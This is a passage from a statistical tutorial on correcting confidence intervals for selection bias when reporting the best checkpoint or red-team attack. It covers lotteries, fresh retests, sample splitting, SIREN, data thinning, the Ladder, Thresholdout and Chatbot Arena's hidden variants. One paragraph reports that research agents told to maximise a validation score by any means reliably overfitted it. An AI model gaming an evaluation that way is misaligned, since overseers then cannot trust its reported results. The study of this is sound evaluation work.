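2. Choose a *regret budget* q. Regret is how far the selected candidate's observed score falls below the top one, and q is the largest average regret the evaluator will accept, in multiples of σ.
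3. Set the *temperature* τ to q/ln(m). A higher temperature makes the lottery more even.
4. Draw one candidate, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/(τσ)).

They prove that this temperature keeps the average regret within the budget for any set of scores. They use q = 1 in their simulations.

The interval is computed as before, except that a gradual curve replaces the cut-off. With the other candidates' scores held fixed, the lottery's formula gives the probability of selecting the winning candidate at each score it might have had. Multiplying the normal curve by this probability gives the distribution of the candidate's score, given that the lottery selected it. The interval contains every μ for which the observed score isn't in the lowest or highest 2.5% of that distribution.

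To compute a polyhedral interval, the evaluator must describe every set of scores for which the candidate would have won, which takes a separate derivation for each selection rule. The lottery avoids this because the evaluator designed it and can calculate its probabilities directly. When errors are correlated, the calculation must shift the other scores along with the selected one, so this method also needs an estimate of the covariance matrix. Bakshi and colleagues prove that the intervals are valid in large samples even when the data are not exactly normal, including for pass/fail scores.

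In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, σ is 14.2 points, mostly because 45 of the attacks are so weak. With q = 1, τσ is 3.6 points. If the lottery selects the attack that scored 60%, the interval for that attack runs from about 53.8% to 64.1%. This interval has conditional coverage and is 10.3 points long, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary interval and 16.8 for the polyhedral interval.

However, the lottery selects that attack only 39% of the time. It selects the one that scored 58% in 22% of draws, and almost all the remaining draws go to the attacks that scored 55 to 57%. The average regret is 1.9 points, well within the budget of 14.2. Bakshi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the probability of missing the top scorer, but for this sweep the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

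A smaller budget makes the lottery more likely to select the top scorer, but it also makes the interval longer. To select the top attack 95% of the time, the red team would need a q of about 0.17, which would lower the bottom of that attack's interval from 53.8% to about 50.5%. In the CROWDED sweep with q = 1, the lottery selects the top checkpoint half the time, and the lower end of that checkpoint's interval is about 48%. This is well above the polyhedral interval's 36.7% but below the 51.8% from a Bonferroni correction, which has only average coverage.

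In a simulation with normal data, Bakshi and colleagues found that polyhedral intervals were 496.2% longer than theirs on average, or about six times as long. The exact ratio means little because polyhedral intervals have infinite expected length, so a few extreme cases can dominate the simulated average. In their simulations with pass/fail data, polyhedral intervals were 70.3% longer when the candidates were close together and 18.5% longer when they were well separated.

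In the simulation with normal data, the zoom correction lacked conditional coverage. More surprisingly, its intervals were also longer than the lottery's. This comparison slightly favours the lottery, which can report candidates other than the top scorers. All these simulations selected three winners instead of one, and the lottery's intervals cover each winner separately, while the zoom correction's cover all three at once.

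### Reporting a candidate that didn't score highest

The lottery worsens a developer's choice of checkpoint less than it seems to. In the CROWDED sweep, the selected checkpoint scores 0.8 points below the top one on average, but most of the differences between these checkpoints' scores are probably due to luck. Only 18% of the differences are real according to the shrinkage estimate, which would make the average loss in true safe-response rate about 0.15 points. A developer that needs a trustworthy figure for the checkpoint it deploys can reasonably accept that loss.

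A red team has more reason to object to the lottery, because its readers expect to hear about the strongest attack it found. A headline about an attack that scored 57% would look evasive beside a published score of 60%. The lottery is easier to defend if the team only wants to show that the model is vulnerable, since a valid lower limit for any one attack is enough for that. But on average the limit will be lower when the lottery selects a weaker attack, and for the SPREAD-OUT sweep locally simultaneous inference already gives a one-sided lower limit of 54.1% for the top scorer.

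The guarantee also depends on drawing only once. If a team repeats the lottery until it selects the top scorer, it is again picking the highest score, and the short interval no longer has its stated coverage. Readers can't detect this from the result, so the team should fix q and the random seed before it sees any scores, and publish both.

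## Testing the winner again on fresh data

The methods so far correct the winner's interval with the same scores used to pick the winner. If the evaluator can score the winner again on items not used in the search, the ordinary interval is valid without correction.

### Why the ordinary interval works again

Once the search ends, the winner and its true score are fixed. The new items are an independent draw from the same pool, so the winner's luck in the search does not affect its luck in the retest. An ordinary 95% interval around the new score therefore contains the true score in 95% of repetitions, whichever candidate won, so it has conditional as well as average coverage.

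The argument holds for any kind of search. The team may have tried 50 checkpoints or lost count, used early scores to decide which ones to train next, or chosen a checkpoint other than the top scorer. It only has to fix its choice before it sees any new scores, and test on items that are independent of everything that shaped the choice.

A drop from 60% to 56% in the retest doesn't mean the checkpoint has got worse, since the first score was probably partly due to luck.

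### The CROWDED sweep with 400 new items

Suppose the winner of the CROWDED sweep responds safely to 56% of 400 new requests. The interval is 56 ± 4.9, or 51.1% to 60.9%. It is 9.8 points wide, compared with 16.5 for the Bonferroni interval and 13.1 for the version that corrects only the lower end.

Most of the improvement is at the upper end of the interval. If this checkpoint's true rate is about 55.6%, as the shrinkage estimate suggests, the one-sided lower limit from 400 new items would average 51.5%, slightly below the 52.3% that the Bonferroni correction already gives. A developer who cares only about a minimum safe-response rate therefore needs a larger retest to gain anything. With 2,000 new items, the lower limit would average 53.8%.

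The developer can safely report the higher of the two lower limits if each is computed at 97.5% confidence, which splits the 5% error allowance equally between them. With two 95% limits, either could be wrong, so the total chance of error could exceed 5%.

Averaging the old and new scores brings back part of the winner's curse. With 50 equally good checkpoints, independent errors and 400 items in each round, the average of the winner's two scores is 2.8 points too high. An ordinary interval for 800 items covers the true rate only about 68% of the time.

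Chatbot Arena faces this problem with models that companies test privately before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 private variants. Arena replied that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes inflates the rating by only about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), the rating of such a model stays preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. A rating based on the fresh votes alone would have none of this inflation. If the rating also keeps the old votes, as Arena's reply suggests, about 60% of the inflation would remain after 2,000 fresh votes were added to 3,000 old ones.

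### Splitting the items you already have

A team with only 400 items can choose the winner on a random 200 and compute the interval from the other 200. Statisticians call this *sample splitting*. The standard error on 200 items is 3.5 points, so the interval extends 6.9 points each way, less than the Bonferroni interval's 8.2.

The choice of checkpoint now uses half as many items. How much this matters depends on how much the checkpoints' true rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as estimated earlier, the checkpoint chosen on 400 items has a true rate that is on average 1.2 points above the typical one, compared with 0.9 points when choosing on 200. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the gains are 10.1 and 9.2 points.

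In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, splitting the data kept both conditional and average coverage. But it selected candidates that scored much further below the top ones than the candidates selected by their weighted lottery did.

A narrower interval also doesn't guarantee a higher lower limit. In the CROWDED sweep, the one-sided limit from 200 held-out items would average about 49.7%, because the held-out score isn't inflated and its standard error is larger. The Bonferroni limit of 52.3% is more useful to a developer who has to show a rate above 50%.

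Splitting gives a narrower interval than a Bonferroni correction once there are about nine candidates. In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, however, locally simultaneous inference gives an interval of ± 6.5 points, which is narrower than the one from splitting, and it uses all 400 items to choose the attack. Splitting is the better choice there only if the red team needs conditional coverage.

### Carrying several finalists forward

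Instead of staking the retest on one candidate, a team can carry a few finalists forward:

1. Rank the candidates in the search and fix a short list of k finalists.
2. Score all the finalists on the same new items.
3. Compute an interval for each from the new scores alone, with a Bonferroni correction for k.
4. Choose a finalist and report its interval.

The correction only has to account for the finalists, no matter how many candidates the search eliminated. With 400 new items, the half-width is 5.6 points for two finalists, 6.0 for three and 6.4 for five. All the intervals are correct at once with 95% confidence, so the team may use any rule to choose a finalist in step 4. For example, it can choose the one with the best average over both rounds, as long as it computes the interval from the second round's data alone.

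Retesting the five leading attacks in the SPREAD-OUT sweep would give an interval of ± 6.4 points, which is no narrower than the one the zoom correction gives without new data. The extra 2,000 model runs would help the red team choose the strongest attack, but the team would need more items per attack to narrow the interval. Retesting only the original winner on 400 items would give ± 4.9 points.

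With only 400 items in total, splitting the sample to test several finalists works poorly. Confidence intervals for five finalists on 200 held-out items have a half-width of 9.1 points, which is wider than intervals corrected for all 50 candidates on the full set.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The best split between selection and confirmation depends on whether items or model runs are scarce. Testing 50 checkpoints on 400 items takes 20,000 runs, while retesting the winner on 400 new items takes only 400 more. If a team can easily obtain new items, confirmation should get a small share of the runs.

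The table divides 20,000 runs between searching among 50 checkpoints and confirming the result. The last column shows the average amount by which the search winner's true rate exceeds a typical checkpoint's, assuming the true rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the errors are independent.

| Search items per checkpoint | Runs left to confirm | Half-width, one winner | Half-width, five finalists | Gain from the search, in points |
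|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 500 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 1.2 |
| 360 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Moving a tenth of the runs from the search to confirmation narrows the interval from ± 8.2 points to ± 2.2, but the selected checkpoint's true safe-response rate is about 0.05 points lower. Using 2,000 runs to confirm one checkpoint also requires 2,000 new requests. Splitting those runs among five finalists would require only 400, because all five could be tested on the same requests.

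A developer can choose the size of the retest based on the decision it will inform. Suppose the developer will release a checkpoint only if the one-sided lower confidence limit on its rate is above 50%, and its true rate is 55%. The checkpoint would pass a retest on 400 items about 64% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 850 items.

### What counts as fresh

A retest removes only the luck that it draws again, so what has to be new depends on the claim.

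| What the evaluator wants to report | What has to be new |
|---|---|
| The winner's true score | Items, and therefore answers and verdicts |
| The winner's average score on this fixed set of items | Answers |
| Whether these particular answers are harmful | Verdicts, preferably from people |
| The procedure's average | Development items, the search itself and test items |

The retest's lower limit also applies to the largest true score in the sweep and to the worst case over all attacks, but its upper limit doesn't.

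Generating new answers to the same items is easy but often leaves most of the inflation in place. Suppose a red team tries 50 equally good attacks like the one in the earlier example, which succeeds every time on half the requests and 20% of the time on the rest. Each attack has its own set of easy requests. On a test of 400 requests, the winner's score is 5.5 points too high on average. With new answers to the same 400 requests, it would still be 3.7 points too high, because the winner was lucky mainly in which requests the test contained.

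If the model's settings always produce the same answer, generating new answers to the same questions removes none of the selection bias. Even with random sampling, many results don't change. Zhang and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 1,001 law questions with each of five prompts, and only 11.6% of the question–prompt pairs produced both correct and incorrect answers.

New verdicts from the same automatic judge are an even weaker check, since the judge may repeat its mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 attack responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Attacks that generate many responses and keep the one a judge rates most harmful were especially likely to benefit from false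 alarms.

Confirmation is a good stage for human labelling because many teams could label the winner's 400 answers by hand, but few could label all 20,000 answers in a sweep.

### How a confirmation test fails

If the winner fails the retest and the team tries the runner-up on the same items, then the next candidate, it is using the confirmation set to choose a candidate. Suppose five checkpoints all have true rates exactly at the required minimum, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Drawing new items for each attempt doesn't prevent this, because the team still gets five chances. The team has to correct for the number of attempts it planned, or follow one of the rules for repeated access to a holdout set.

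**Near-duplicates.** A random split can put a request in the search half and a reworded copy in the confirmation half. Suppose 400 requests consist of 200 pairs, and each candidate always gets the same result on both members of a pair. The split divides about half of the pairs, which inflates the confirmation score by a third as much as the search score. With 50 equally good candidates, that is about 3.2 points. Keeping each pair in one half removes the bias, but the confirmation half then holds only 100 distinct requests, so the correct half-width of the confidence interval is 9.8 points.

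Duplicates are common in safety tests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the items in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, are near-identical to others at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench items are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that only 162 of its 200 safety questions were distinct and calculated that ordinary intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.11. That factor could be too small, because the average counts every copy and some groups of duplicates are large, with up to 12 members. If the questions in each group always got the same result, the factor would be 1.56.

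A checkpoint may have been trained on the confirmation items. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, also appeared in the safety data used for training, 185 of them word for word. The researchers removed the overlapping prompts before reporting results. If a checkpoint responded safely to every leaked request and to 55% of the others, its score with that share of leaked items would be 63.8%. A retest on more items from the same source would probably be just as inflated.

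Some safety tests have only a few dozen tasks because each one takes an expert days to build. Suppose the best of 50 checkpoints passes all 40 tasks in a test. With a Bonferroni correction, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 15.9%. If the team instead uses 20 tasks to choose the checkpoint and the winner passes the other 20, the limit is 13.9%. Both limits are too high to be much use as evidence of safety, and checkpoints will often tie for best when they are compared on only 20 tasks.

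### SIREN: averaging over many splits

A single split wastes data, because each item serves only one purpose, and another random split might give a different winner. SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 for software that tunes prompts automatically, averages over many splits:

1. Run the search on development items, then freeze the shortlist of candidates it produces.
2. Score every candidate on the shortlist on a separate evaluation pool.
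3. Divide the pool at random into a selection half and a held-out half.
4. Give each candidate a weight proportional to exp(score/τ), using its score on the selection half. This rule is called *softmax*, and τ is its temperature.
5. Use these weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new random divisions, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

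To compute the interval, SIREN first calculates how much each item contributes to the final estimate, both directly through the held-out scores and indirectly by changing the weights. It then applies the multiplier bootstrap described earlier to these contributions, with 2,000 repetitions. Within each repetition, an item keeps the same random multiplier across all splits, because it can be in the selection half of one split and the held-out half of another.

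SIREN uses weights because its theorems require a smooth selection rule, such as softmax. If the rule picked only the highest score, a tiny change in the data could switch the winner and make the estimate jump. The bootstrap would miss these jumps because it works with small, smooth changes.

Zhang and colleagues compared a hard choice with softmax by simulating two candidates on 500 items. With a hard choice, coverage of the 95% interval fell to 89.8% when the gap between the candidates was moderate, because the bootstrap underestimated the standard deviation by up to about 15%. With softmax, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%, and between 93.9% and 95.9% in another set of simulations with 2 to 10 candidates and 100 to 2,000 items.

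They also simulated up to 50 equally good candidates on 500 shared items. The best score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 with 50, while SIREN's average error never exceeded 0.4 points. In a similar simulation with 50 candidates, coverage was 49.3% for the ordinary interval around the best score and 94.4% for SIREN's interval.

### What SIREN's estimate describes

SIREN's softmax spreads the weight over the whole shortlist, so its estimate is a weighted average of the candidates' scores, not the winner's score. The simulations used a temperature of 0.1, but the experiments with real models used 1. With scores between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives nearly equal weights. A candidate that scores 60% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 50%.

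Suppose a red team put all 50 attacks from the SPREAD-OUT sweep on the shortlist, and the scores on both halves matched the observed ones. The best attack scores 60%, but the estimate would be about 17% at a temperature of 1, 54% at 0.1 and 59.6% at 0.01. A low temperature brings the estimate close to the winner's score but also restores the abrupt switching that the method is meant to avoid.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two tuning programs and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. They compared four ways to report the tuned score and checked whether each correctly showed the tuned prompts to be better or worse than the default prompt. The table gives the average size of the error in points and the number of correct verdicts. The common target is the softmax average, and each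 method's own target follows that method's selection rule.

| Method | Error, common target | Correct verdicts, common target | Error, own target | Correct verdicts, own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 109 | 0.22 | 165 |
| One split, hard choice | 1.67 | 121 | 1.28 | 126 |
| Ten splits, hard choice | 1.30 | 135 | 0.56 | 148 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 167 | 0.24 | 165 |

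SIREN's large advantage on the common target comes mostly from using the same softmax rule as that target. When each method is judged against its own target, reporting the best score does as well as SIREN. But this second comparison overstates how well reporting the best score works, because it treats the candidates' averages on the existing items as their true scores and so ignores any luck in the winner's average.

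SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the shortlist. It doesn't account for the different candidates another run of the search might produce, so the interval doesn't apply to the search procedure's average score. Zhang and colleagues examined this gap by rerunning a search on five development samples, with two random seeds each. The softmax average for one fixed shortlist was 0.47 points below the average score of the prompts returned by the repeated searches. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −2.98 to 1.89 points, too wide to show that the two averages agree to within a point.

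For a developer who will deploy one checkpoint and has a separate evaluation pool, it is simpler to choose the checkpoint before using the pool and then compute an ordinary interval from the whole pool. SIREN is better suited to describing how a tuning program performs when the deployed system will spread its use over a shortlist.

### Splitting each score instead of the items

*Data thinning* splits a single score into two independent parts, one for choosing the winner and one for computing the interval. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) introduced it for families of distributions, such as the normal and the Poisson, in which the sum of independent variables from the family also belongs to the family.

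Thinning splits a normal score X with a known standard error s into two parts, X + W and X − W, where W is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The parts are independent, and each has the same mean as X and a standard error of √2 × s. If a checkpoint's score on 400 items has a standard error of 2.5 points, each part has a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as a score on half the items. Thinning therefore gives no more precision than sample splitting, but it works when the evaluator has only the final scores. If the candidates share items, the random numbers must have the same correlations as the scores' errors, so the evaluator has to know those correlations as well.

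Thinning can't split a single pass-or-fail result into two independent parts that both carry information about p, the probability of a pass. Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues prove this in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (2023). Any method of splitting the result has one set of output probabilities for a pass and another for a fail, so the probabilities of each part, and of the two parts jointly, are linear in p. If the parts were independent and both depended on p, their joint probabilities would be products of two linear terms and some would contain p², which contradicts linearity.

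A count of passes can be thinned because it combines several results that can be divided. For 400 independent requests, this amounts to picking 200 of the results at random, which is ordinary sample splitting. If the count comes from ten attempts at the same request, thinning splits the attempts into two groups, which provides fresh answers but no new requests.

*Data fission* does not require the two parts to be independent. The evaluator only needs to know the distribution of the second part given the first, and computes the interval from it. Perry and colleagues used data fission to compute intervals after the noisy selection described earlier. Their version requires independent normal errors with a known standard error, so it is a poor fit for a short pass/fail test with few failures.

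## When the candidates cannot all be listed

A retest on fresh items works even if nobody recorded the losing candidates. A team that can't run one has to correct the original score, and most of the corrections described so far need a complete list of candidates with their scores. The table shows which methods still give a valid interval for the winner's true score when that list is incomplete.

| Method | Losing scores discarded | Only a ceiling on the count known | Search adapts to earlier scores | Some candidates hidden |
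|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Works | Works with the ceiling | Needs a count of all possible candidates | Works with a ceiling |
| Locally simultaneous, zoom | Need a cap on the lost scores | Need a cap on the lost scores | Fail | Fail |
| Polyhedral, independent errors | Needs the runner-up's score | Needs the runner-up's score | Fails | Fails |
| Fresh retest | Works | Works | Works | Works |

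### The losing scores are gone

Suppose a red team knows that it tried 50 attacks but kept only the best result, 60% on 400 requests. It can still compute the Bonferroni interval, 60 ± 8.2 points. It can't use the locally simultaneous, zoom or bootstrap corrections, because they require the losing attacks' results.

A partial record can be enough to keep the narrower interval. Suppose the team's log of the SPREAD-OUT sweep contains the top five scores and a note that no other attack exceeded 20%. Each lost attack then trailed the best by at least 40 points, which is more than the screening margin of 38.9, so the locally simultaneous interval is still ± 6.5. If the log contains only the top five scores, any lost attack could have scored as much as 55%, so all 45 have to stay in the correction and the interval goes back to ± 8.2.

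If the errors are independent, computing the polyhedral interval requires only the top two scores, not the number of candidates. But here its lower limit is 48.0%, well below Bonferroni's 51.8%.

### Only a ceiling on the count is known

A Bonferroni correction can use an upper bound on the number of candidates, and a large overestimate widens the interval only slightly. The table assumes 400 items and extends the count to a million candidates. Its last two columns give one-sided upper limits for a different winner, a checkpoint selected for having only 2 failures in 400 requests.

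| Ceiling on the count | Half-width, in standard errors | Half-width, in points | Failure-rate limit, normal | Failure-rate limit, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.29 | 8.2 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 500 | 3.89 | 9.7 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 5,000 | 4.42 | 11.0 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 13.6 | 2.4% | 5.5% |

A bill can put an upper limit on the number of candidates. If a team paid for 2 million answers and each full test takes 400, it completed at most 5,000 tests. But a team that drops weak candidates early must also count those, since with better luck they would have stayed in testing. If it sometimes stopped after as few as 20 answers, the limit is 100,000 candidates and the interval's half-width is 12.6 points.

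The last two columns show that the normal approximation is unreliable this far into the tail. With a ceiling of a million, the correction allows each limit an error probability of one in 20 million, but a checkpoint whose true failure rate equals the normal limit of 2.4% would produce two or fewer failures in about one of every 260 tests. The problem is much smaller for scores near 60%, where the exact and normal lower limits differ by about a tenth of a point. Limits this extreme also depend on the items being independent, and a few undetected duplicates could easily matter more than the choice of formula.

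A reader who doesn't know how many candidates there were can instead calculate the largest number for which a claim would still be supported after correction. If a checkpoint's true safe-response rate were 50%, it would score 60% or more on 400 requests about 37 times in a million. A winner's score of 60% therefore supports the claim that its true rate is above 50% even after correcting for about 1,300 candidates, but it supports the claim that the rate is above 55% only if there were no more than two.

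### A search that writes new candidates

Many attack searches use the scores so far to generate new prompts based on the ones that worked. The correction then has to cover every candidate the search could have produced, not just the prompts it tried, because different test items would have changed the early scores and led to different prompts.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple way to count them. Suppose the feedback from the test can take at most N different forms. Once the search's random seed is fixed, each form of feedback leads to one particular candidate. If the interval for any such candidate misses with probability at most β, then

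P(the interval for the search's candidate misses) ≤ N × β,

because the miss must occur for at least one of the N. Feedback of b bits can take 2^b forms, so the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction for 2^b candidates. For 100 bits, the half-width is about 12 standard errors, or 30 points on a 400-item test.

The interval is still usable after a little feedback. Suppose a red team tests 50 attacks, tells a colleague only which one won, and the colleague writes ten variations on it. Any of the 50 could have won, so there are 500 possible variations. Adding the original 50 gives 550 candidates and a half-width of 9.8 points. If the colleague instead learns the top five in order, the count rises to about 2.5 billion and the half-width to 16.8 points.

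Feedback after every candidate adds up quickly. The next table covers a search that tries 50 candidates in turn on the same 400 items. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is only slightly loose at these distances.

| Feedback after each candidate | Possible candidates | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 9.7 |
| Whether it beat the best so far, stopping after 7 new bests | 16 million | 15.9 |
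| Whether it beat the best so far, with no such stop | 560 trillion | 21.7 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10 points | about 10^51 | 38.9 |
| Exact score | over 10^127 | 61.0 |

An attack generator that uses the target model's answers gets far more feedback than this. A 100-character text made up of only letters and spaces can take more than 2^400 forms. Counting the possibilities gives no useful interval for such a search, so the team needs fresh items.

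These bounds allow for the worst possible search. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple search that can still inflate a score considerably. Someone who knows nothing about a yes/no test submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and submits their item-by-item majority vote. The kept sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 400 items, 50 random sheets would give a combined sheet that scores about 58%, and 400 sheets would give one that scores about 71%. The true score is 50% in both cases. An ordinary interval around 58% would miss the true score, but the 8-point excess is far smaller than the 61 points that the bound allows for.

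### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit again and again to a public leaderboard. It limits what each submission can reveal:

1. Choose a step size η before the competition starts.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test set.
3. If it beats the last published best score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
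4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can rise only about 1/η times. This keeps the number of possible feedback histories small. Blum and Hardt prove that after t submissions, the published score is within ε + η of the highest true score submitted so far, except with probability at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1),

where n is the number of test items. With a well-chosen η, the error after k submissions shrinks roughly as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k/n).

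This estimates the largest true score in the sweep. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions when each may depend on the earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't give an accurate score for every submission.

The theorem is of little direct use on a safety test. For 50 submissions and 400 items, the best choice of η gives an error bound of about 44 points at 95% confidence, and 10,000 items would still give about 15. In their experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version with no fixed step, which publishes a new score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. They call this rule primarily heuristic. Under a version of the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the rule's error was no larger than chance would produce across the same number of random submissions, while a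 standard leaderboard's score became badly biased. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the rule gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this idea to construct confidence intervals for models submitted by AI agents that do machine-learning research. After each submission, the agent learns only whether the model beat the best so far. With a budget of 50 submissions and at most seven new bests, each new best gets an interval, and all the intervals are correct at once with 95% confidence. On 5,000 items, the half-width is 2.4 points for the first new best and 4.7 for the seventh. For pass/fail results, a sharper inequality can narrow these intervals by up to about half.

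Across eight datasets, the agents produced models at least as good with one-bit feedback as with full numerical scores. A team that runs an automated search over checkpoints or prompts could therefore try one-bit feedback, probably with little loss in model quality, as long as the search receives no other information about the test items.

The protection depends on having one definition of "best" and one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria, where users can choose the weights. A model that isn't a new best under one weighting may be a new best under another. As a result, many more submissions reveal information. For a fixed number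 of criteria, the required test size grows as log k. Once the number of criteria is of order log k, the required size grows as √k, the same rate as for answering every question accurately.

They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with 5 to 10 criteria. Their attack submitted random rules for choosing which of two models answers each prompt, then combined the rules by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw the task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The combined rule then ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. This happened in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. Safety reports that publish separate scores for many kinds of harm give the more detailed kind of feedback. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and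 Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a different remedy, for a team that has two sets of items. The team can use the first set freely, but it can reach the second, the holdout set, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on both sets.
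2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, return the average from the first set.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

A candidate that does equally well on the first set and the holdout set reveals almost nothing about the holdout items. When the averages disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single item. This property is called *differential privacy* and comes from research on protecting personal data. It implies that later candidates can't fit the holdout set closely. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout items, as long as the number of candidates that overfit the first set is at most about the square of the number of holdout items.

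The constants make the formal guarantee impractical here. The theorem requires about 1.3 million holdout items to answer 50 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one overfitted candidate. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use.

Their experiment used looser settings and gave more encouraging results. They generated 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst picked variables that correlated with the labels on both a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 items each, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout set. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, which was the tolerance they had chosen. In a second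 test, with 20 informative variables, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

### How much reuse hurts in practice

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, and the resulting overfitting appears to be small. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) scored existing image classifiers on newly collected versions of two well-known test sets. Accuracy fell, but each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Gains that came from fitting the old test would have shrunk. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports drops of 3–15% on one set and 11–14% on the other, and attributes them largely to differences between the old and new images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) mentions a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That comparison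 is cleaner because the organisers held back test items from the same source.

The reasons remain uncertain. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are simple. They had an agent search for good models, compressed its strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and gave the prompt to a new agent that had no access to the validation items. The new agent largely matched the original agent's performance.

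This evidence doesn't transfer easily to safety tests, which are much smaller. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so a classifier with 75% accuracy has a standard error of only 0.19 points. Even the best of a million equally good classifiers would score about one point too high on average. On a 400-item test, it would score about 12 points too high.

An automated attack search also optimises for a high score more exclusively than most researchers do. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the agents reliably overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Those gains disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce the strategy from a short prompt.

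### Hidden variants on Chatbot Arena

Readers of someone else's leaderboard may not know that losing candidates existed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, where providers could test variants privately, publish the best one and withdraw the rest. Its audit, based on data from January to March 2025, attributed the 27 private variants mentioned earlier to Meta, which tested them in the month before it released Llama 4, and found 16 more on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten private variants, and academic laboratories had none.

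To show what this allows, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Arena is right, since the difference is about 1.1 standard errors, but a provider can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher rating.

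The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the best rating among a growing number of variants. It reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objects that the simulation just draws ratings from a normal distribution, so the chosen variance determines the result. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes each.

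When variants differ in skill, picking the best one gives the provider a real gain in addition to the winner's curse. Part of the dispute is about this gain, which Arena considers a benefit of testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion* considers an unfair advantage over providers who submit once. An interval for the winner has to correct only for luck, whose effect depends on the number of votes. The two copies' ratings had margins of about 20 points each way, and with margins that wide, the top rating among 27 identical variants would be about 21 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes per variant, it would be about 10 points too high, going by Arena's figure.

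A reader can correct for hidden variants using an upper limit on how many there were. An interval of ± 20 points becomes ± 32 if the provider chose from 27 variants and ± 33 if it chose from 43. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests across all providers, so a limit of 1,000 per provider is generous, and it gives only ± 41. The exact number matters little, but assuming one variant when there were 27 makes the interval much too narrow.

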